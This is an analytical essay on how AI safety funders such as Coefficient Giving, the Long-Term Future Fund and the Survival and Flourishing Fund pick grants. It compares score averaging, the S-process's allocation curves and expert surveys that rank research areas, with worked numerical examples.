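In 2026 Coefficient Giving put more effort into creating organisations that nobody had proposed. Staff look for a gap in the field, recruit someone to fill it and help that person start. They closed one of their open calls to make time for this work.

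Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes a public version of this search, which uses talent scouts and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. Staff listed dozens of organisations they would like to exist, but founders can pitch other ideas. *Will AI take power*, a page of summaries from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says the grantmaker Max Nadeau most wants independent assessment of AI companies' safety claims, research on aligning far more powerful systems, and shared infrastructure for the field.

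Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three grant sizes: $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea, $2 million to $20 million for launching an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million for expanding one. Promising candidates send a proposal with their track record and plans. The strongest then have a short pitch meeting, and staff aim to decide quickly afterwards.

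The case for discretion is strongest when someone must notice that an option is missing, because a rubric can rank only the options already listed. An NIH panel, for example, can score only the applications it receives. Identifying what is missing is the kind of open-ended question that even Meehl left to experts.

Choosing a founder is a more ordinary prediction than choosing a gap, and the evidence from hiring applies to it. If the pitch meeting is an open conversation, it has the weaknesses of an unstructured interview. Staff could ask every founder the same questions and score the answers before discussing the pitch as a whole. This would take little extra time, and staff would still use their own judgment to choose the gaps.

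Grant officers may wait a long time to learn whether they chose well. Coefficient Giving warns founders that they will have limited feedback and must spend years working toward the absence of a catastrophe, an outcome that is "nearly impossible to measure".

### The record of staff forecasts

Staff can check some of their judgments sooner. Open Philanthropy began recording numerical predictions about grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. For example, an investigator might predict a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by a certain date.

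Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined the results. Staff across all the organisation's causes, including farm animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI, had made 2,850 predictions, and had marked 743 of them true or false. Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − result)²

where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217. Volunteers without training in the first year of a large forecasting tournament scored about 0.21, though on different questions.

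The score has three parts:

0.217 ≈ 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

About half the predicted events happened, so a forecaster who knew only that would score 0.250. The 0.037 is resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, and could have been as high as 0.25. The remaining 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration, which occurs when, for example, events given a 70% chance don't happen 70% of the time. Staff had a fairly good sense of how uncertain they were but limited ability to tell which events would happen.

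A resolution of 0.037 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 between forecast and result. That is far above the 0.09 correlation between NIH scores and citations, but predicting whether a grantee will hire two people by June is much easier than predicting how often other scientists will cite its work. Staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on each prediction, so they might do better with more effort.

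Forecasts at the extremes matter most for hits-based giving, where a grant's value rests on a small chance of a huge success. Misjudging that chance by a factor of two makes the estimate of the grant's value twice or half what it should be. Events that staff rated above 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. Among predictions of 10% or less, staff gave an average probability of 6%, and 12% came true.

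Prieto warns that staff usually scored their own predictions and hadn't yet scored many that were due. The choice of events to predict is a larger problem for an alignment funder. Most were milestones within a few years, and an alignment team could meet every one of them while working in a direction that never reduces risk. Some predictions were close to being about the staff's own opinions, such as whether they would want to renew the grant.

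The database could still help settle the dispute about rubrics. If investigators also scored each new grant on fixed criteria, the organisation could later compare how well those scores and the investigators' forecasts predicted the same milestones. The comparison would cover only short-term results, but the organisation could start now and have some answers within two years.

### Too few grantmakers

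In May 2026 Coefficient Giving appealed for more people to do this work. It said dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people could find and vet the opportunities. It also said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

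The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, questioned this. The fund recruits people from the field for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. Alexander named five organisations, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He argued that if this quick method works, Coefficient Giving could use it too, and if it does harm, the fund should stop.

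Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's teams, replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. It may want to depend less on one donor. More money might help it do some good, but less than the funder's bar requires. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for somebody to have time to investigate it. He also expected the new hires on his team to spend most of their time on strategy and creating projects, which takes far longer than judging applications.

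The point about the funding bar resolves Alexander's dilemma, because a grant can be worth making and still be worse than Coefficient Giving's other options. The point about the queue supports much of the argument, because if staff already respect an organisation but haven't had time to investigate it, a quicker method could get money to it sooner.

How carefully a funder should investigate grants depends on whether it is shorter of money or of investigators' time. Suppose a careful investigation takes four weeks and finds a grant that does 1.3 units of good, while a quick one takes a week and finds a grant of the same size that does 1 unit. A funder with money for only ten grants should investigate carefully, because it will get 13 units instead of 10. If it has plenty of money but only one investigator, quick investigations are better because they yield 4 units every four weeks instead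 of 1.3. The calculation changes if quick investigations let through harmful grants. Another participant in the exchange cited the organisation's early grant to OpenAI as one that looks bad in hindsight.

A simple rule could therefore be useful even if it were slightly less accurate than a grantmaker. For example, an established grantee might get a modest increase if it had met its milestones and spent its last grant as planned, unless there was a serious concern. Grantmakers would then have more time for new organisations, for which there is little evidence and no proposal to score yet.

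By September 2026, Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations and removed some approval steps, but staff time was still the main limit on its work. 80,000 Hours warns that, for the same reason, much of the new money for AI safety could take years to reach anyone. The short-term evaluators whom Alexander defends work on a much smaller scale. Manifund puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's planned giving for 2026 at $20 million to $40 million, a few per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit.

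## Fund managers who vote with numbers: the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Coefficient Giving's grants usually rest on the judgment of one investigator and one approver. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), two smaller funders of AI safety work, consult more people. Each person forms an overall view of an application and expresses it in numbers, and a fixed rule turns the numbers into grants.

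Voting with numbers resembles using a rubric, but instead of combining scores on several criteria, these funds combine overall scores from several people who have each weighed everything privately. The scores therefore record less than a rubric would. If an interpretability project averages 2.4, the number doesn't show whether the managers doubted the method, the applicant or the budget, so a funder couldn't add up such scores to compare interpretability with debate.

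### A score from −5 to +5

The LTFF made small grants to early-stage projects, often a few months' pay for one researcher. EA Funds, the programme it belonged to, reports more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. In the year to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and accepted 263.

The Long-Term Future Fund explained its method in August 2023. One manager, the principal investigator, looked into each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above its funding bar. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023. A later post from the fund describes borderline applications but gives no number. The fund's managers decided to close it in 2026.

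The funding bar rose when donations were scarce. To show donors what their money would support, the managers ranked six months of applications by average score and worked out how far down the list different budgets would reach. They then made up examples that resembled the real applications.

| Money for six months | Bar | Example of a grant this budget would add |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year's pay for a researcher with a new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
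| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months' pay for a graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year's pay for someone whose earlier grant had produced little to move into agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Travel to present an alignment paper that the managers did not think especially valuable ($2,000) |

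The scores were precise only near the funding bar, because managers mainly tried to judge how likely a grant was to reach it and spent little effort on separating good applications from superb ones. A 5 therefore meant something like "definitely fund this", not that the grant would do twice as much good per dollar as a 2.5.

In principle, a score of zero meant a grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant the project would do harm. Managers have said they didn't always vote this way. One would give a low positive score to a project that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another would give the negative score but offer to change or delete it if others felt strongly.

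These habits could determine whether a project got a grant. Suppose two managers gave it a 4 and the third had mild doubts. If the third voted 1, the average would be 3.0, which clears a bar of 2.9, but if the third expressed the same doubts with a −1, the average would fall to 2.3. The fund briefly tried giving votes different weights but went back to a plain average.

### What an average does to a disputed project

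Suppose a project needs an average score of 2.9 to pass. A project that gets 3 from each of four managers passes. Another project gets 5 from two managers, 1 from a third and 0 from the fourth. It averages 2.75 and fails, although half the managers gave it the highest possible score.

A project with only one enthusiastic manager has a harder time getting funded. If one of four managers votes 5, the other three must average at least 2.2 to reach a bar of 2.9, up from 1.0 when the bar was 2.0.

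The result also depends on who votes, because only the principal investigator had to vote. If the manager who gave the disputed project a 0 had been too busy to vote, its average would have been 3.7 and it would have passed easily.

The LTFF's scale also contributed to the problem because, like a 1-to-5 rating, it had no room for very large differences. Suppose the two supporters believe the disputed project would do 20 times as much good per dollar as a grant that just meets the funding bar, and the two sceptics believe it would do no good. The average belief is ten times the bar, but the supporters can vote no higher than 5. If the fund had averaged estimated multiples of the bar instead, one manager with an extremely high estimate could have outvoted everyone else.

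The LTFF said it tried to be "very willing to fund weird things" that its managers believed in. Its rule made this harder whenever several managers voted on a project and some didn't believe in it, unless they chose to defer.

*Closing the LTFF* (2026) gives several reasons for the decision. Other funders now make many similar grants, the most unusual grants were often legally awkward for the charity that hosted the fund, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. The managers also retired the name because they thought the fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". In other words, they didn't expect a new team to inherit that record by using the same scale and bar.

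About $1 million will start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team. Up to three-quarters of the remaining money will go out mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform. Its allocation method, developed for SFF, treats disagreement very differently.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in grants, chosen with the help of 12 evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. About $29 million of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

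SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". It has seven steps.

1. An applicant normally needs a speculation grant, an advance from one of a group of trusted people called speculators.
2. Recommenders skim every eligible application and investigate some of them.
3. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount after which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between.
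4. Software simulates the grants that would result. Recommenders vote on what to discuss, then revise their curves until the end of the last meeting.
5. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them direct more money.
6. The software gives the recommenders turns. At each turn, a small sum goes to the application that the recommender values most at that point, given what everyone has already contributed.
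7. The funder can adjust the final amounts.

The curves can never rise. This suits an organisation that can always use a little more money, but not a project that needs a full year's salary before it can start.

An invented example shows how taking turns affects the allocation. Ana, Ben and Cara can each direct $100,000. Three teams have applied, and each recommender's curve is a straight line that falls from the value of the first dollar to zero.

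| Team's work | Value of first dollar to Ana | Value of first dollar to Ben and to Cara | Amount after which more is useless | Grant under the S-process | Grant if their curves were averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantees | 8 | 0 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 8 | $400,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Debate | 1.5 | 6 | $300,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Ana gives everything to theory because, even once it has $100,000, she values its next dollar at 4, more than a dollar for either of the other teams. Ben and Cara start with interpretability. Once it has $100,000, they value its next dollar at 6, the same as the first dollar for debate, so they split the rest equally between those two teams.

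If the software averaged the three curves and spent the whole $300,000 by the average, theory would get nothing, because its first dollar would be worth only 2.7 while the last dollars for interpretability and debate would each be worth 3. Under the S-process, one supporter is enough to get theory a grant, and Ben and Cara can't stop it however low they rate theory.

Ana doesn't even have to be very enthusiastic. If she valued the first dollar for theory at 3 instead of 8, all her money would still go there, because she would still value the other teams less. SFF says the system favours projects that at least one recommender is "excited to fund", but a project can get money just by being a recommender's favourite. This is less of a problem when recommenders can hold money back for a later round, as SFF has allowed in the past.

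### One champion or an average

SFF's 2025 round used both approaches. Alongside the 12 people, the software ran a "synthetic mean recommender", which directed $3.58 million using the average of everyone's curves.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, was recommended for $1,607,000, none of it from the synthetic recommender. FAR AI, another research organisation, got $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the synthetic recommender. Many people seem to have liked FAR AI moderately, while a few liked the institute a great deal.

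This isn't a clean comparison, because the synthetic recommender's allocations depended on what the people had already given. The institute may have received so much from its supporters that, according to the average curve, another dollar was worth more elsewhere. SFF could check by rerunning the software and using the average curve to allocate the whole budget.

Whether the champion or the average is a better guide depends on why people disagree. If Ana has studied learning theory for years and Ben and Cara haven't, an average gives her estimate only a third of the weight. But the most enthusiastic person in a group may have made the largest mistake. Suppose 12 recommenders assess a worthless project, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The highest of the 12 estimates will be about 1.6 units too high on average, while the average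 of all 12 will typically be wrong by 0.3. Choosing projects by their highest estimate therefore tends to favor ones that someone has overrated.

The S-process limits how much money such mistakes can waste by making champions spend their own share. If Ana is wrong about theory, she wastes $100,000 that could have gone to her second choice, but she doesn't lose any of Ben's or Cara's money. The funder can also give less money to a recommender with poor judgment. In 2025, the three recommenders on the "Freedom" track, which focused on avoiding concentrations of power, directed an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for the six on the main track and $0.6 million for the three on the "Fairness" track. Tallinn's opinion of the recommenders probably affected the grants as much as any recommender's opinion of a project.

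Limiting the money doesn't help if a project could do harm. Some alignment research may also make AI systems more capable. A recommender who thinks a project is dangerous can only decline to fund it, try to persuade its supporters, or object publicly. At least two recommenders publicly disowned the $667,000 recommended for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, in 2025. Under the LTFF's rule, a few negative votes would probably have blocked a grant like that. A funder could use the champion rule for projects whose worst outcome is wasted money and require wider agreement for the rest.

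Having one champion on the panel may not be enough. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds already had a speculation grant, so an unusual project usually needs a supporter among the speculators too. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, complains in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that SFF's management has been risk averse and has strong opinions about which grants to allow.

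SFF can also use the curves to estimate how it would divide a larger budget, as it did in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). With another $5 million, the AI evaluator METR would get an extra $220,000. With another $15 million, it would get $1.21 million. The LTFF's scores could show which applications a larger budget would reach, but not how much more money an organisation could use well.

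### Strategic scoring

Averaging scores gives managers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three LTFF managers gave a project 4 and a fourth thought it deserved 1. If the fourth voted 1, the average would be 3.25, and the project would pass a bar of 2.9. By voting −1 instead, the fourth manager could lower the average to 2.75 and block the grant. Using the median would remove most of this power, since the median would be 4 either way.

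Exaggeration achieves much less in the S-process. If Ana multiplied all her values by ten, her order of preference would stay the same, and so would her grants. Ben couldn't take money away from theory by rating it lower, because he already gives it nothing.

A different temptation is to hide one's support for projects that other people will pay for. Suppose Ana values interpretability as highly as Ben and Cara do. If she reports this, the software will put $20,000 of her money into interpretability and $80,000 into theory. But Ben and Cara will respond by moving $10,000 to debate, so interpretability will end up with only $10,000 more than if she had contributed nothing to it. If she pretends to value it at 2, theory will get the full $100,000 and interpretability will still have $150,000. Judged by her true values, the pretence makes the whole round a little under 2% better.

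That is a small reward for misleading her colleagues, who can see her curves and ask about them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, agrees that people can game the system to some extent, but says they can't do it without making it obvious. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI and has been an SFF recommender four times. He also credits SFF with getting everyone to agree not to play games and shutting out those who try. That may be harder to do on a larger platform where people don't know one another.

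Applicants can influence the numbers too. In the example, Ben and Cara give interpretability $150,000. If they had believed that the team could use at most $200,000 instead of $400,000, they would have given it $100,000 and put the other $50,000 into debate. A team that can make a convincing case for a large budget will get more money, even if its first dollar is no more useful than another team's, so recommenders have to judge the size of the request as carefully as the quality of the work.

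### Changing scores after discussion

Both funds let people revise their numbers after hearing from colleagues. This can correct mistakes, such as when Cara knows that Ana's favourite theorist is about to take another job. It can also make people agree for no good reason. In the staged NIH reviews, members of each panel gave closer scores after discussion, but separate panels still disagreed about the same applications.

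An average already reflects the sceptics' views before any discussion. If discussion makes the enthusiasts more cautious, the sceptics' views in effect count twice. The S-process partly protects against this. In the example, Ben could talk Ana down from 8 to anything above 2.5 without changing the grant to theory. But if he persuaded her that theory was useless, the team would lose its whole grant, because it had no other supporter.

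The champion rule also does little for unusual ideas if all the recommenders think alike. Tallinn has tried to avoid this by recruiting people with very different worldviews, as Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons*, the platform's launch post.

SFF could measure how much discussion changes the grants. Recommenders have both initial and final versions of their curves, and the software can produce grants from either. SFF could run the 2025 round on the initial curves, list the grants that discussion added or removed, and check in a few years how the affected projects had done. A funder would need to keep its initial scores as well as its final ones to make this comparison.

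### Nine minutes per application

The LTFF saved time by giving each application to one principal investigator and making other votes optional. Most of its managers spent the bulk of their time on research, policy or running organisations, because the fund wanted the judgment of people doing the kind of work it paid for. The drawback was that a grant could depend on how one busy person read the application.

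SFF asks for much broader reading. Its main round in 2026 had places for 12 recommenders, who all had to at least skim every application with a speculation grant. Mowshowitz says there were over 200 applications and recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on the whole round. That is about nine minutes per application, before subtracting time for meetings. By comparison, the Mediating Assessments Protocol would take about 30 hours for a single research direction.

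Mowshowitz has consistently spent more than the 30 hours, sometimes several times as many. He already knew many of the applicants, but he still felt "starved for time" and thought the process was breaking down. Recommenders had to return to every application several times, often in short sessions, and nobody could keep 200 of them in mind. He also found it strange to spend so few hours on sums that could rival a person's lifetime earnings. He still thinks well of the process overall and says better software and AI tools helped.

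His account suggests that the curves are less exact than they look. A recommender who has read an application for nine minutes can probably say whether it seems promising, but has little basis for deciding whether extra money would stop being useful to the team at $200,000 or $400,000. In the interpretability example, that choice changes the grant by $50,000.

Lightcone Commons keeps the curves' basic logic but requires less of each evaluator. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, can ignore subjects they don't know, and don't have to attend meetings. Habryka expects new evaluators to need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and 20 to 30 hours in each later round. Several funders can take part and share the cost of projects they all want. If one would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets,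 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. No funder or evaluator can veto another's grant.

Specialising should help with the shortage of time. It also fits the champion rule, since one person who understands a project is more useful to it than 12 who have skimmed it. But it makes the choice of evaluators more important. Habryka suggests that a funder who trusts no one on the platform yet should spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates before deciding whom to follow. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $1 million earns $20,000. They earn it by convincing funders to trust their judgment, usually years before anyone could know whether the research they chose made AI safer.

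## A survey that ranked 105 AI safety research areas

The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ask people to judge applications. For *Expert Survey*, published in May 2025, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked experts to score whole lines of research instead. They multiplied average importance by average tractability, a formula close to one that the funder with $10 million might use.

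### Questions and respondents

O'Brien and colleagues divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories. Respondents rated their agreement with two claims about each area, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The importance claim was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The tractability claim was that an extra investment of about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

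The team had picked papers to illustrate each area, and mainly invited the people who wrote them. Of 515 people invited, 53 took part, about half of them from universities. Respondents chose the categories they knew and could skip unfamiliar areas. They made 546 assessments, or about ten per person and five per area.

One area had 16 ratings, but 29 had fewer than three on at least one question, so O'Brien and colleagues left those 29 out of the ranking. Many of the 76 that remain have only three or four ratings. The ranking omits every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. It also omits tests of whether AI can do AI research, although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes ways to measure such automation among its priorities. An area may be missing simply because few respondents worked on it. Respondents also suggested 16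 directions that were not on the original list.

### The ranking

The table shows the top five areas, the bottom three, and some others relevant to the funder's choice between interpretability, debate and theoretical guarantees. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
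| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
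| 45 | AI designs that allow safety proofs | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 60 | Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 74 | Why very large networks generalise well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The geometry of training | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Respondents preferred practical testing to theory. Nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluation, detection or monitoring, while the bottom three are all about the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

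Interpretability has no single rank because O'Brien and colleagues split it into several areas, which ranked between 13th and 60th. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that people can make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. Debate ranked 32nd, but if the survey had split it into experiments and theory, one of the two would probably have ranked higher.

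The published list of the 15 "most promising" areas also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues state that all 15 averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two averaged below 4 on tractability. One, understanding how language models reason, scored only 3.5 and also appears on their list of important areas where progress is hard. The areas ranked 16th and 19th met the standard but are missing from the list.

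### How much the order means

Neighbouring areas in the ranking differ by about 0.2 points on average, and one person's answer can change a score by much more than that. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all strongly agreed that it was important. If one had merely agreed, the area would have come third. Uncertainty quantification, the study of how confident a model should be, came 35th with four ratings. If one expert had answered one step higher on both questions, it would have tied for 19th.

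O'Brien and colleagues published the variance of the ratings for the areas with the most and least agreement, which allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If the two sets of ratings are independent, the standard error of a product is about

√(tractability² × variance of importance ÷ n + importance² × variance of tractability ÷ n)

where n is the number of raters. Experts agreed most about detecting abilities that a model hides during tests, which came sixth. With 16 raters and variances of 0.38 and 0.20, its standard error is about 0.8. A 95% range for its score runs from about 17 to 20, or from roughly 3rd to 16th place if the other scores stay fixed.

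Respondents disagreed most about AI designs that allow safety proofs, the area closest to the funder's theoretical guarantees. Its variances were 2.63 and 2.97, on a scale where the maximum is about 4. The standard error of its score is 2.5, which gives a range of about 8 to 18, or roughly 10th to 71st place. The survey therefore doesn't show whether theory is a better choice for the funder than debate. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 53 respondents were a random sample of experts, when about nine in ten of those invited didn't reply.

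The survey is better at separating the extremes. Nine raters largely agreed on monitoring AI agents, and its range of about 17 to 22 is far above the scores at the bottom. A funder could sort the areas into a few broad groups but should give little weight to the order within each group.

### Experts who rate only what they know

Asking specialists keeps out guesses from people who have never read the relevant papers. But as a result, different people rated different areas, so a high score may reflect generous raters. For example, two groups might rate two equally good areas. If one group gives its area 4 on both questions, the product is 16, which would tie for 19th place. If the other group gives 4.5 on both, its area would score 20.25 and place second. NIH corrects for this by ranking each application against others that the same panel reviewed, but the survey makes no such correction.

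Specialists may also favour their own work, but the survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether they did. Specialists could also be harsher on their own field, since reviewers in Boudreau's grant competition gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality. In the survey, the ten specialists who rated the use of AI feedback in training gave it low averages of 3.1 and 2.8.

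Comparisons within a category are more reliable because mostly the same people rated all its areas. Debate ranked first among the five methods for supervising advanced AI, with eight to ten people answering each question. That ranking is better evidence about debate than its 32nd place overall. A future survey could make the categories comparable by asking everyone to rate the same few familiar areas, then adjusting for how generously each person rated them.

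Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues see as a strong signal. But people who rate ten areas each will nearly always find one they like. If each area had an independent one-in-three chance of meeting that standard, 98% of respondents would find at least one that did.

### Adding or multiplying

As with the funder's three directions, the ranking can depend on whether the funder adds or multiplies the scores. Suppose an important but difficult area scores 4.8 for importance and 2.4 for tractability, and a balanced area scores 3.5 on both. The difficult area ranks higher if the funder adds the scores (7.2 to 7.0) but lower if the funder multiplies them (11.52 to 12.25).

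Multiplying scores is right when they measure amounts and one scales the other. If importance is the harm that a complete solution would prevent, and tractability is the share of the solution that $10 million buys, their product is the harm that the money prevents. An area where the money buys no progress therefore scores zero, however important it is. Adding is right when the criteria measure separate benefits, as when a grant both produces a result and trains new researchers.

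Adding is also right when the scores are logarithms, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original amounts. 80,000 Hours scores global problems this way, with two extra points meaning a tenfold difference. On that scale, the difficult area's lead of 0.2 points would make it about 1.26 times (10^0.1) as good as the balanced one.

The survey's scores record how strongly people agree with a claim, so they are neither amounts nor logarithms. An expert who is sure that one area would prevent a $20 billion loss and that another would prevent human extinction should strongly agree with the importance claim for both. The ratio between two areas' products also depends on the number at which the scale starts. The top area's product is 4.6 times the bottom area's on the survey's scale of 1 to 5, but it would be almost ten times the bottom area's if the same answers were scored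 from 0 to 4.

The choice of rule made little difference to the ranking. Adding the averages leaves the same 16 areas at the top and moves no area by more than about eight places. Areas that experts considered important were usually ones they also considered tractable, and Dawes's work on weights suggests that the exact rule matters little when criteria rise together. Some of the correlation between the two ratings may be a halo effect, since the same people answered both questions.

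Multiplying averages can also hide whether the same raters gave high answers to both questions. Suppose two of an area's four raters answer 5 to both questions and the other two answer 1 to both. Both averages are 3, so the published score would be 9, but multiplying each rater's own answers and then averaging the products gives 13. If instead two raters answer 5 and 1 and the other two answer 1 and 5, the published score is still 9, but the average product is only 5. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* argues more generally that ignoring correlations between factors can distort an estimate, and that the distortion tends to grow with uncertainty. O'Brien and colleagues could check for this distortion using the individual answers.

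### Stretching the scale

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked 68 projects in AI security, a neighbouring field that includes protecting AI systems from theft and containing rogue agents. Fourteen workshop participants rated importance from 1 to 5. To allow for tenfold differences in value, which a 1 to 5 scale hides, the researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, matching the descriptions that participants had seen. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4, and a 1 counts against the project. O'Brien's scale had no negative values, although one respondent worried that work in the top-ranked area could also help make AI more capable.

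The stretched scale gives enthusiasts a lot of influence. If ten experts all rate a project 4, its converted average is 10. If three of them switch to 5, the average rises to 37. A project that five experts rate 5 and five rate 1 averages 45, so it beats one that all ten rate 4. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also favours projects with a few strong supporters, but its supporters each have a limited budget, while the survey's experts can give as many 5s as they like.

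### What others already spend

O'Brien and colleagues left out neglectedness, but the omission matters less than it seems. The formula for good done per dollar includes neglectedness only because it defines tractability as progress per percentage increase in spending. The survey asked about a fixed sum of $10 million, so an accurate answer would already account for how crowded the area is, and multiplying by neglectedness would count that twice.

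This works only if respondents know roughly how much money each area has, and the survey didn't tell them. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless describe tests for dangerous abilities as underfunded. Their direct evidence from the survey is thin, because only five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work named a lack of funding for top talent as the main obstacle. The weight neglectedness deserves is also disputed, and *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours overrates it.

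Gekker and colleagues did include it. Seven more experts rated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing projects with the same aim. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

Having different people rate importance and effort was a sensible protection against the halo effect. The formula gave a very different ranking from importance alone. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems came first for importance, with 46.89, but its cost-effectiveness was 0.18. A public collection of security guidance came first for cost-effectiveness, with 2.29, although its importance was 8.75. By the published scores, developing ways to audit AI companies and their systems was the only project in the top ten on both measures.

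Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies about fivefold and cost-effectiveness about a hundredfold, so effort and crowding largely determined the second ranking. The count of existing projects is crude, because a small team and a national programme each count as one project and private work is missed. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security testing and auditing, and they disclose that several recommendations could expand its market.

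### Areas that depend on one another

O'Brien's respondents scored each area separately, as if the value of one didn't depend on progress in another. Suppose interpretability alone would prevent 4 units of harm, debate 2 and theory 1, but debate and theory together would prevent 8 because the theory shows how to train the debaters. A funder who can afford two directions and relies on the separate scores will choose interpretability and debate, which would prevent 6 units if their benefits add up, 2 fewer than debate and theory.

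The areas at the top of the survey have this problem too. A test that detects a model deceiving its users prevents harm only if someone can then retrain the model, restrict it or keep it off the market. When rating importance, experts had to assume that solutions would be put into use, so they may have credited the test with benefits that also depend on one of these remedies. Similar areas can also overlap. Six of the top ten involve evaluating dangerous abilities, so a funder who has paid for five such programmes will probably gain less from the sixth.

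Experts could score combinations instead, but 76 areas form 2,850 pairs. A funder would have to shortlist areas by their separate scores, then ask about combinations within the shortlist. A shortlist of six areas has only 15 pairs, which a panel could discuss in a day.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) maps the field without ranking it. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed a draft at a conference in April 2025, and the final version groups research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also describes overlaps between these areas, such as assessment tools that are useful for both designing a system and controlling it later. The 2026 edition adds society's resilience to AI failures as a fourth area and lists work that supports all the other areas, including secure facilities for outside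 testers and shared reporting of incidents. A rubric could easily undervalue such work, because most of the benefit appears in other areas.

### What a ranking adds

A map like this does little to help a funder decide what to turn down. The 2026 edition lists three critical priorities: preventing and preparing for misuse, making openly released models safer, and testing and controlling systems that resist oversight. Together they cover a large part of the field. 100 researchers can more easily endorse a list that includes everyone's work than one that ranks some of it last.

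O'Brien and colleagues point out that earlier overviews had not ranked research directions. A ranking makes a claim that other people can dispute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts on the severity of AI risks but didn't ask how feasible or effective the remedies were, so a funder couldn't learn from it where money would help.

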